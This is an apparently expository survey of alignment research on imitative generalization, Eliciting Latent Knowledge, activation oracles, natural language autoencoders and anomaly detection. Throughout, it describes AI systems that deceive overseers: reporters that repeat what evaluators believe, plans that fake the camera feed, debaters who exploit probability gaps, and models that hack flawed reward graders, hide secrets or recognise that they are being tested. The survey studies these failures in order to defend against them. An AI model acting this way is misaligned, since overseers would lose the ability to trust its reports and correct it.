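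1. People judge how plausible various guides are, and how likely various labels are if a given guide is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment. Since people find it hard to state such probabilities outright, they compare pairs of guides or answers instead.
2. A search looks for the guide with the highest total score, with the networks standing in for people.
3. As the search reaches new guides, people judge some of those too, and the networks retrain. Otherwise they would be scoring guides unlike any they had learned from.
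4. People use the finished guide to label a random sample of $D'$. A final network learns to imitate these labels and then labels the rest.

People use the guide to generalize from $D$ to $D'$, so the networks only copy human judgments on examples like the ones they trained on.

The objective is Bayes' rule in logarithms. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives, a person who could read the whole dataset and update correctly would give each guide a posterior probability proportional to

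$$P_H(z)\prod_{(x,y)\in D} P_H(y \mid x, z),$$

so $z^*$ is the guide that this person would consider most probable. A single best guide can still mislead. Suppose the three surviving theories about a future theft are that the thief will use the door (probability 0.4), climb to the skylight (0.3) or send a drone through the skylight (0.3). The best single theory points to the door, yet the skylight is the likelier way in. Christiano therefore wanted $z$ to express a whole range of hypotheses with their weights. The prior term then becomes a penalty for weights that stray from what people believed beforehand, and if the search finds the right weights, the result is the same as a correct Bayesian update.

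In imitative generalization, people predict from the guide and their own common sense, so a guide that leaves out useful knowledge scores lower. A simpler scheme would train a network to predict and to explain its predictions, and would penalise explanations that seem suspicious, but nothing would tie those explanations to how the network actually reached its predictions.

This also makes the scheme useful for rewards. In the SmartVault, $D$ would contain past plans and the footage that followed. If a plan hangs a photograph in front of the camera and the guide explains this, a person who uses the guide to predict the footage also learns that the picture on the screen doesn't show whether the diamond is there, and can score the plan accordingly. However, people could predict the footage equally well with a guide that states only that the camera shows a diamond whenever motor 3 runs. Only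 the prior counts against such a guide, so people have to judge bare regularities less plausible than explanations of what is happening in the building.

The networks may also fail in ways that a random sample won't reveal. Suppose the final network gives a disastrous answer to one question in 100,000 on average. If it trains on 10,000 human answers and then answers 100,000 questions, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through training without a disaster and about a 63 percent chance of at least one in use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a network could imitate people only as a means to some other end, and stop when it can tell that nobody will correct it any more. People can use imitative generalization to learn what a good answer would be, but they need separate methods to prevent rare or deliberate failures.

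### The husky on the grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds. Every husky in $D$ stands on snow, while some of those in $D'$ stand on grass. Two guides fit the training images equally well. In one, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks much like a wolf, and in the other, an image shows a husky if its bottom half contains many white pixels. A typical network's architecture doesn't favour the sensible guide.

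Suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ has 200 images and that either guide leads people to give each correct label a probability of 0.98. People give the wolf description a prior of one in a hundred and the pixel rule a prior of one in a million. In nats, the units of the natural logarithm, the scores are:

| Guide | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −4.6 | −4.0 | −8.6 |
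| White pixels in the bottom half | −13.8 | −4.0 | −17.9 |

The wolf description scores better by 9.2 nats, a factor of 10,000, and the whole difference comes from the prior. Someone who then sees a husky on grass will recognise it from the description.

The prior only decides between descriptions that fit the data about equally well, though. Snow may be easier to spot than a wolfish face, so people using the pixel rule might give each label a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.98 using the wolf description. The pixel rule would then gain about 0.01 nats per image and overtake the wolf description at 908 images. With more data biased in the same way, the search would therefore choose the wrong rule again, unless it also found a better description of huskies.

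A similar calculation shows what readability can cost. Suppose that people using the best readable guide give each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.95, while an opaque model gives 0.99. The readable guide is then behind by

$$1000 \times \ln\frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 41 \text{ nats}.$$

The opaque model gives the full set of labels a probability almost $10^{18}$ times higher. With a million labels, the gap grows to about 41,000 nats. No prior can make up for that, because a rival who wants accurate predictions doesn't care how plausible the model looks to people.

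On unfamiliar data, the person with the guide can predict better than the opaque model. If the opaque model has learned the pixel rule, it might give the correct label a probability of only 0.1 for a husky on grass, while the person with the guide still gives 0.95. The opaque model loses about 2.25 nats relative to the guide on each such image, so 18 of them among 1,000 new images are enough to erase its lead. A rival can respond by collecting photographs of huskies on grass, so the guide's advantage lasts only where new situations are hard to sample in advance, as with plans that nobody has tried.

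Barnes admits that dog breeds are an unexciting case, because people could give the labellers a breed guide or let them study $D$. The method is for cases where no such guide exists and the pattern is too complicated to infer from a few examples.

### What form could the guide take?

Barnes sees several problems with using a long text, the obvious choice. It might take far too long to read. It is also hard to search for, because training can calculate the effects of the many tiny adjustments that improve a network, but there is no comparable way to adjust the words in a long document. One remedy is to have people propose guides, train a network to imitate their proposals, and search among the network's suggestions.

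Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge may not fit into words at reasonable length. People learn to recognise dogs more easily from examples than from descriptions, though adding diagrams to the descriptions could help because human vision is so good. It is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

The guide could instead be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. The search would adjust the network's weights and the notes together. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears and that the last neuron indicates a husky. People could then label images by running the network, and use the detectors for fur, paws and tails to answer other questions about the picture. Barnes compares this with the task of a blind labeller, who would have to compute edges from pixel values by hand if given only text, but with annotated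 detectors would only need to know which ones are active. The search could also start from a network already trained on $D$, which would contain many of the right features.

However, the notes have to be true. Calling the snow detector a husky detector would not worsen predictions on the training images, so the prior has to penalize the mistake. If people can see that a strong snow signal activates the "husky" neuron without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, they will judge the note implausible. Nobody yet knows what kind of notes would let people make such judgments about a large network, or capture everything it has learned.

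A text might also work if people had help reading it. Christiano imagined a library of facts and rules of thumb, with two AI systems debating what to predict about an example, assuming everything in the library is true. The debaters would cite the few passages that matter, so nobody would have to read the rest. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting someone consult Wikipedia for a few hours before each answer. The answers would be better than the person could give unaided, but they would still reflect human judgment. If the library were too large to write down, a network could produce any given word of it on request.

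About a year after the first proposal, Christiano moved away from the idea of a library much larger than the network that generates it, and concluded that $z$ would have to resemble the structure of the opaque network. That network's weights are already a compressed record of what can be learned from the dataset, and a competitive guide has to contain as much information. The annotated network therefore seems the most realistic form, but choosing it gives up much of the hope of avoiding the hard part, because people would again be trying to understand something a lot like a large neural network.

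### Microscope AI

At that point the scheme comes close to Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Its users train a predictor in the ordinary way, study what it has learned and apply that knowledge themselves instead of using the predictor directly. Barnes describes imitative generalization as a search for the human-readable object that Microscope AI would extract from a trained network. Both approaches need such an object to exist. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if the guide has to mirror the weights, imitative generalization may become a version of Microscope AI.

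Some evidence suggests that extraction can work on a small scale. The OpenAI Microscope collects pictures of what the important neurons and layers of several image networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team that built it learned a lot about distinguishing dog breeds while playing with it. But this knowledge is visual, which makes it easier for people to absorb, and it is hard to say how much of what the networks had learned the team picked up.

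Microscope AI uses ordinary training, which makes it easier to keep competitive. But people may fail to extract some of what the network knows without noticing, whereas knowledge missing from a searched-for guide makes its predictions worse. Microscope AI is also safe only if the predictor isn't pursuing aims of its own while people study it. Users would check for this by looking for optimisation inside the network, but a good world model has to do some optimising. For example, to predict what a skilled thief will do next, it must work out which moves are good for the thief.

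Human decisions informed by the predictor may be good enough when there are only a few important choices to make, as in managing a company. People are too slow to control a robot's fingers or the thousands of actuators in a SmartVault. For those tasks, they would have to use what they had learned to define a reward for a planner, and the planner would need a model to search in.

### Can people judge a whole guide at once?

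Using a large guide is easier than judging it. To label a picture of a dog, a person needs only the passages about similar dogs. But the objective also contains $\log P_H(z)$, which, taken literally, is the log probability that every statement in the guide is true. If one statement is certainly false, that probability is zero. If a guide has 1,000 statements that each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.00004 if the statements are independent and 0.99 if they are all versions of one claim. These log probabilities differ by 10 nats, more than the 9.2 nats that separated the wolf description from the pixel rule. So people can't score a guide even roughly without knowing how its statements depend on one another.

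*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, 2022) argues that this may be very hard to know. For example, "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", the same statement with "big" for "large", and "huskies are closely related to wolves" might each have a probability of 0.9. The probability that all three are true is still about 0.9, because they tend to be true or false together. Adding "tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers it to about 0.8. A person can see which statements are related when there are only a handful. But a neural network that generates statements can usually move from huskies to tomatoes through many small changes, and nobody can say where one topic stops and the other begins. The statements therefore don't fall into separate groups that people could judge one by one.

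*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that researchers had already produced such paths with a sentence-generating network. Along one path, "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it". A guide that contained both statements would have a probability of zero, so each statement would need its own probability, which complicates the calculation further.

People cope with this in daily life by arguing from a few statements at a time. Irving asks whether the same approach could work for a guide. It would require what Irving calls the $n$-way assumption, that the probability of the whole can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of $n$ statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that this is not literally true. Take the three claims that the roll is in {1, 2}, in {1, 3} and in {1, 4}. Any two of them are both true only if the die shows 1, which has probability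 1/4, and the same holds for all three. If we replace the last claim with "the roll is in {2, 3}", each pair still has probability 1/4, but the three claims can't all be true. The probabilities of the pairs therefore don't determine the probability of all three claims.

A dishonest debater could exploit such gaps. Twenty paraphrases of one claim, each with a probability of 0.9, have a joint probability of about 0.9. A debater who claimed they were independent could argue that the joint probability is only 0.12.

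Rohin Shah, whose exchange with Irving appears in the same document, thought that ordinary debate might still work. Suppose debater A says that the guide has probability $10^{-30}$, with $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. Debater B accepts the first figure but says that the second should be $10^{-11}$, for a total of $10^{-24}$. They keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single sentence, and a person decides. Irving objected that this seems to assume the $n$-way assumption with $n = 2$, since the person judges only one or two statements at the end. Shah replied that the person couldn't immediately judge the last sentence given all the rest of the guide, so the debate would have to continue, with the debaters quoting from the rest as they would from any large source. Neither could describe such a debate in detail, and Irving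 took that as some evidence that no workable version exists.

Judging statements locally also allows a kind of lie that no single argument exposes. If at most one of twenty forecasts can come true, a system could still claim a probability of 0.1 for whichever forecast is under discussion. Each claim would sound reasonable, but together they would add up to 2, when the total can't exceed 1. Irving thinks a working version of the scheme would have to sample widely enough to detect this and push the probabilities down.

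He takes an everyday example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An adviser who talks to two people separately could give them contradictory advice by recommending stimulus spending to one and a higher minimum wage to the other. In a comment on the document, Evan Hubinger suggests letting each debater point out what the opponent would have said in other debates. This catches the adviser's inconsistency, but not one spread over so many answers that nobody can show it to a person.

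People may still be able to judge a guide despite these difficulties. Irving hopes that the $n$-way assumption is nearly true and that designers can leave a safety margin for any departures from it. He compares this with numerical software, which rounds its numbers. In a well-designed calculation, even an arbitrarily clever adversary can't find inputs that push the error past a known bound. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for human judgments about large guides. In a later reply to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving saw one alternative, which is to get true answers from an opaque model after training and let the system act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

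### What have experiments tested?

None of the experiments below tests imitative generalization as a whole. A full test would use people's judgments for both the prior and the likelihood, search for a guide to a large dataset, and compare the result with the best opaque model on familiar and unfamiliar data. Barnes said on a podcast in 2021 that she and her colleagues had a direction that looked right, but no version in mind that seemed likely to work. Since then, researchers have tried several of the parts, mostly with language models in place of people.

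*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) comes closest to a search for a readable guide. It improved a language model's performance by changing the model's written instructions rather than its weights. The method, GEPA, runs the model on some tasks and shows the examples, responses and rewards to a second language model, which proposes better instructions. GEPA keeps the best-performing instructions for the next round. In the terms used above, the instructions are $z$, the model that follows them replaces the person, and the reward replaces the likelihood.

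The post *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* describes experiments on tasks deliberately chosen because their reward functions had loopholes. When the prompt search found a loophole, the resulting instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and kept the legitimate gains. People can rarely remove a strategy this way when it is stored in weights. The post calls such methods "legible learning" because they store what the system learns in a form people can read.

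The experiment has no human prior, and the instructions stay readable mainly because language models tend to write ordinary English. The instructions also accumulate distracting and unhelpful passages, so Biddulph and Carroll explored a way to shorten them. They also used a model trained with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, to guide the search and bring its performance closer to that of reinforcement learning. The larger limitation for a world model is that the instructions contain only what the system learned during the search. Nearly all of the model's knowledge about the world remains in its weights, where nobody can read or delete it.

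Searches for written rules succeed on some tasks and fail on others that look just as simple. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its hypotheses about a dataset. It scored 96.7 out of 100 on one task, Shoes, but 50.0 on another, Zendo, where the hidden rules include "a red object on the left" and "a green object adjacent to a blue object". Such rules had generated the Zendo data, so a short, correct text existed, and the low score reflects the difficulty of finding it rather than a limit on what words can express. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current one might search much better.

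*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) directly compares learning in weights with learning through written reasoning. GPT-4.1 predicted the outcomes of research ideas with about 51 percent accuracy. Training it on the outcomes of past ideas raised this to 77 percent, but training it on its own written reasoning resulted in about 48 percent. The weights evidently encoded information about which ideas succeed that the written reasoning didn't contain. The 41-nat example describes this kind of gap, but the gap here probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring readable reasoning, because the written reasoning was of low quality and nobody had searched for a text that would make the predictions as accurate as possible.

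*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) comes closest to the Bayesian side of the scheme. A user describes a problem in plain language, and a language model writes many candidate statistical models for it as short programs. The method fits each candidate to the data and averages their conclusions, giving more weight to candidates that explain the data better. If two candidates are equally common among the language model's suggestions, but one gives the observed data four times the probability, that one gets 80 percent of the weight. Averaging avoids the problem with a single best theory, as in the example of the door and the skylight. But the prior comes from the language model, so the result depends on which candidates it tends to write, and these may not be the ones people find plausible.

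That substitution would save a great deal of human labour, and researchers can partly check it. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths) adapts a method that psychologists use on people. The method chains a model's inferences together, each starting from the previous result, and over many steps the answers come to reflect the model's prior more than the original data. Using it on both people and models could show where their priors differ on simple quantities. A guide to the world consists of sentences, however, which are harder to compare. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of work on hypothesis discovery, finds that the ambiguity of natural language makes written hypotheses difficult to evaluate. One workaround it describes scores generated rules by how closely their wording matches rules written by experts, using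 a collection of 1,200 pairs of facts and rules. This score is of little use for defining rewards, because sentences such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is in the picture" share most of their words but mean different things.

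## Can an opaque predictor be translated after training?

Searching for a readable guide may reduce accuracy, or may produce something almost as opaque as the network it was meant to replace. The alternative is to keep the competitive predictor and train a reporter to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for success. The system with its reporter must run in about the same time as the original predictor, it must predict about as well, and it must never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one. The first two are fairly easy to meet because the predictor hardly changes, so nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the third.

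"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't formally define "knows", but it lists signs of knowledge. In its SmartVault example, the predictor knows that the diamond is gone if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the diamond and improves its predictions. It argues that this is enough to work with, because every method so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the predictor knows.

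A reporter could also fix a problem with the search for a guide. Christiano and colleagues expect the most useful instructions the search can find may amount to "Run this physics simulation, it's great". People could follow them and predict well without learning whether anyone in the simulation is alive. A reporter would connect the simulation's contents to what people care about.

### Two reporters with the same score

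The obvious way to train a reporter is to collect scenes in which people are sure what happened, ask them whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. A weak AI runs the vault in these scenes, so any tampering is easy to spot. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate how this can fail by modeling both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Once some of the values are fixed, the net gives probabilities for all the others. The predictor's net has the actions at the top, the video at the bottom and many variables in between, which might range from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The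 system predicts by fixing the actions and the first part of the video, computing the probabilities of everything else, and outputting those for the second part. Any tampering that affects the video must appear somewhere in the probabilities it computes. The person has a different net with its own variables.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers from the predictor's variables after converting them into the person's, much as the short program in the coordinate example turned grid positions into "inside the SmartVault". The other, the human simulator, takes only the actions, the first part of the video and the predicted second part from the predictor, and infers what a person would conclude from seeing them.

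| Scene | Correct answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| Someone hangs a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| Someone hangs a perfect photograph over the lens | No | No | Yes |

Only the first three scenes can supply training answers, because people would get the fourth one wrong. The two reporters agree on those three, so the data doesn't distinguish them. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Better judges don't remove the problem, because the reporter may learn to simulate them instead, and the two reporters will still disagree about whatever those judges can't see.

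Christiano and colleagues admit that real predictors are much messier than Bayes nets. Their method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. The failure doesn't have to be likely. They see little reason to trust a strategy that fails even when the predictor is tidy, and they would rather not rely on luck in how training shapes a network. Someone who expects ordinary training to generalise honestly can accept every counterexample and still doubt that any of them will occur in practice.

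### Penalties that favour translation

If we can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, we might be able to by some other property. A regulariser is a term added to the training objective that penalises some property of the network besides its errors. Christiano and colleagues looked for one that would penalise the human simulator more than the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity can rule out the human simulator when the predictor is small, but not when it is large, which is when people most need the penalty. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, which can't be simple, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator has to deal with every kind of variable the predictor contains, so it can grow with the predictor. Suppose a model of a person takes a billion bits to describe, and a translator takes one percent as many bits as the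 predictor. If the predictor takes ten billion bits, the translator takes only 100 million, and the penalty favors it. If the predictor takes a trillion bits, the translator takes ten billion, and the penalty favors the human simulator.

The same scaling argument applies to a penalty on computation time. The direct translator has an advantage because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. But translation takes longer as the predictor's model gets more detailed. If the vault's grid is refined from one centimetre to one millimetre, the sum over it grows from 125 million terms to 125 billion, while simulating someone who watches a minute of footage takes the same time. Christiano and colleagues still think that time penalties give translation a real advantage. They also suggest that the penalties could be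 useful even when they fail, because if a bad reporter has to do something like direct translation internally, imitative generalization might be able to extract that part.

The human simulator also relies on the predicted video, which is downstream of nearly everything else in the predictor's model, while the direct translator can use the variables that cause the video. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for depending on downstream variables. But the upstream variables determine the video, so a reporter with access to the position of the lens and the contents of the photograph can work out what the screen will show, and from there what a viewer would believe. The penalty then means the human simulator needs more computation, but doesn't rule it out. It may also penalise honest answers, because some questions are about downstream things, such as what the camera will show.

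Consistency checks rely on the tendency of false answers to contradict each other. Suppose a plan fakes the camera feed. A person who reads only the list of actions might give the diamond a 50 percent chance of being safe, then say 99 percent after seeing the predicted footage. But the predictor is 99.9 percent sure that the footage will look like this, so a person who trusts the predictor should have said about 98.9 percent (0.999 × 0.99) before seeing it. Comparing the two answers would catch a naive human simulator.

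A slightly better cheat would answer 98.9 percent from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth, and in general several consistent stories fit the same evidence. They also suspect that cheating may take less work than translating when the predictor is large enough, because the work needed to look consistent depends mostly on the checks people can apply and hardly at all on the predictor's size. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some check might yet give translation a large advantage.

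None of the four penalties works in the worst case, but the failures are less discouraging than they look. The authors first thought the hard part would be finding any objective that favored the direct translator. By the end, several of their ideas did so in the simplest cases, and the authors were no longer sure whether the problem had a fundamental obstacle or only many technical ones. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

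### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct.

The paper uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These are Bayes nets with added nodes for decisions, which the agent makes, and utilities, which score the outcome. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. In one example, an agent sees a piece of computer code and must decide whether it is correct. An engineer evaluates the answer, and the utility depends on the evaluation. If the engineer can't observe directly whether the code is correct, no arrow runs from the truth to the evaluation, and the utility can't depend on the truth except through the engineer's best guess.

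A distributional shift replaces some of the probabilities in the diagram, for example when the programmers start hiding their bugs. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for each possible shift, and it is robustly capable if every policy maximises expected utility. For instance, if a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable forecaster rewarded for accurate forecasts stops relying on the gauge.

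The agent's beliefs form a second diagram, $\mathcal{M}^A$, which may differ from the true one. If $o$ is what the agent observes, then $y$ is an honest answer to a question about the variable $Y$ when

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}.$$

Honesty therefore means giving one's best guess, which isn't always the truth. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will make some honest mistakes. But Friedl and colleagues show that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to identify the truth, the honest answers are the true ones. This suggests that rewarding true answers would be an easy way to get honesty.

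The theorem shows why this comes without a guarantee. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of situations available for training, and assume that the evaluator is always right in $\mathcal{S}$ but makes mistakes somewhere outside it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Within $\mathcal{S}$, the evaluator's best guess is always the truth. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator believes" therefore earn the same reward, and the same policies are optimal for both.
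2. Consider an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess in every situation. It is optimal throughout $\mathcal{S}$.
3. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ has no grounds for rejecting this one, so it may produce it.
4. In some situation outside $\mathcal{S}$, the evaluator is wrong. The agent repeats the mistake, even if its own model of the world implies the right answer.

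This agent works like the human simulator, except that the evaluator it simulates doesn't have to be human. If it trains on 1,000 pieces of code that the engineer has labelled correctly, both it and an honest agent get all 1,000 right. If they then see 50 programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent can report all 50 as flawed, while the simulator reports none.

The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which affects 20 of the 1,000 programs. The honest agent now scores 980 and the simulator still scores 1,000. Only the simulator is optimal, so Friedl and colleagues can prove that every robustly capable agent will be a simulator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because no agent can gain by trying to predict them.

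The third step shows only that training may produce a simulator. The theorem doesn't give a probability that it will, and in real training gradient descent finds some networks far more easily than others. The result is best read as showing that a perfect record on checked answers can't establish that a reporter is honest. An argument for honesty has to appeal to something else, such as a penalty on computation, a known bias of the training process or a measurement of the network's internal state. Christiano and colleagues were already looking for these, and the theorem doesn't rule any of them out.

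It also makes the problem easier than it is in two ways that matter for rewards. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes ontology mismatch. They also count a single best guess, without a probability, as an honest answer. If one plan keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.95, the honest answer to "Will the diamond be in the vault?" is "yes" for both, so a reward based on that answer is the same for both plans.

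### Training models to read activations

Experiments on this problem use language models, because people can plant a fact in one and test whether a reporter finds it. Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four datasets for *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, in which several measurements can all look good either because the outcome was good or because someone tampered with them. Their detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, though none was close to perfect. Mallen and colleagues then trained "quirky" language models that made systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. A probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, could still usually recover the right answer from the middle layers. The best kind of probe closed 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75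 percent on questions harder than any it had trained on.

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. More recent tools feed a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, into a second language model that answers questions about them in free text. Pan and colleagues trained such a model on question-answer pairs about activations in *LatentQA* (2024). Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended the method to much more varied training data in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

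An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder words, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation $v$ from the examined model to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The oracle then trains on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about instructions the model was given. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, which need no human labels, it predicts the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion, so compute is hardly a concern at this stage.

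The main tests used models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another task, in which a model obeyed coded instructions that it would not reveal, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best such method scored 52 percent. The oracles had never seen activations from a model with a planted secret, so they generalised beyond their training. But a reward that is right 21 percent of the time, or even 59 percent, is too inaccurate to use.

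Another of the paper's tests checks whether a decoder behaves like the human simulator. A decoder might reconstruct the text that the examined model was reading and answer from that text, without using anything the model had inferred, just as a human simulator answers from the predicted video. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave the models only a name, so the text didn't contain the answer. Oracles for the open models got about 14 percent of the answers right, compared with about 5 percent for a copy with no special training, and the oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent. Some of what the oracles output must therefore come from what the models had learned. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the facts may not have been firmly present in the activations. The open models gave the right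 answer over 80 percent of the time when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

The oracles also guess. Nobody trained them to express uncertainty, and they often give a definite answer that is wrong.

### Explanations that must reproduce the state

An activation oracle learns from answers that somebody already has. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by testing an explanation in a different way. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. The two train together to make the recovered activation $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original. With $\bar{h}$ for the average activation, the measure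 of success is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

which is 0 if the text is no better than knowing the average, and 1 if it reproduces the activation perfectly. The pairs in the paper reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

The objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a code that people can't read. Early runs, which began from untrained copies, sometimes degenerated into garbled text. The researchers now start by training both models on summaries written by Claude, and the text stays readable. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

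This affects which of the two reporters training favors, because the main part of training has no human answers to imitate, and a description of what a naive viewer would believe will reconstruct the activation badly if the activation also encodes the tampering. However, the summaries that start the process are another model's guesses about what a language model must be "thinking", and nobody has carefully studied what biases they introduce. The objective also doesn't weight facts by importance. If the fact that the diamond is fake accounts for 0.1 percent of the variation in the activations, omitting it lowers an explanation's score by only 0.001.

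The explanations have revealed facts that people could then confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's English had been a translation. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. In another test, they replaced the rabbit in an explanation with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state while it wrote a couplet. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

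The method can also reveal what a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. Explanations showed such signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The signs appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Nobody can observe whether the model actually represented its situation that way, so the researchers checked whether the signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, which they generally did.

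But explanations contain many false statements, and the rate doesn't fall with more training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's explanation included a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur in the explanations for several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. An analyst testing a hunch can tolerate these errors, but a reward function needs accurate details, such as whether an object is a diamond or a photograph of one.

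Explanations can also leave out something important. The researchers examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade language models. Explanations taken from just before the middle layer revealed this motive and helped an auditing agent find it without access to the training data. Explanations from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the model's odd habits, but not the motive behind them. Someone who read only the explanations from the later layer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

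Generating the explanations also takes a lot of computation. Each one is about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) long, so a planner that scored 10,000 candidate plans from a single activation each would generate five million tokens, and a real plan would need many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to explain every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

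Other designs aim for answers that are easier to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a concept decoder by Huang and colleagues that passes the activation through a small set of learned concepts before a model answers questions about it, so each answer has to rest on those concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, read concepts off the intermediate layers with a single linear map per layer. In preliminary results, this method found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, plans to train a model on the results of experiments on another model, with each experiment written as a short program. Running the program supplies the correct answer, so the training data would contain no human misjudgments for a simulator to copy. This works for questions about how a model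 behaves, such as whether it does worse when told that it is being tested, but not for questions that running a program can't answer, such as whether a diamond is really in a vault.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output. Defining a reward is more demanding than monitoring because a planner will search for cases where the readings are wrong.

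### Asking why the predictor expects a diamond

ARC has largely stopped looking for a better way to train reporters. In late 2022 Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which sidesteps translation by checking whether a prediction of a diamond has the usual explanation. In ordinary scenes, some explanation in terms of the predictor's own variables shows why the camera keeps showing a diamond. When a plan fakes the feed, the prediction looks the same, but that explanation no longer accounts for it. A system could detect this without anyone knowing which variable stands for the diamond.

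Translating an opaque predictor after training requires a precisely defined kind of explanation that a computer can find and check for a large network. Proofs are too strict, because hardly anything interesting about a trained network has a proof of manageable length. ARC therefore began to study heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them. For example, an alarm might sound only if 20 switches are all on, each of which is on half the time. Treating the switches as independent gives a probability of one in 1,048,576. If someone notices that two of them share a wire and are always both on or both off, the estimate doubles to one in 524,288.

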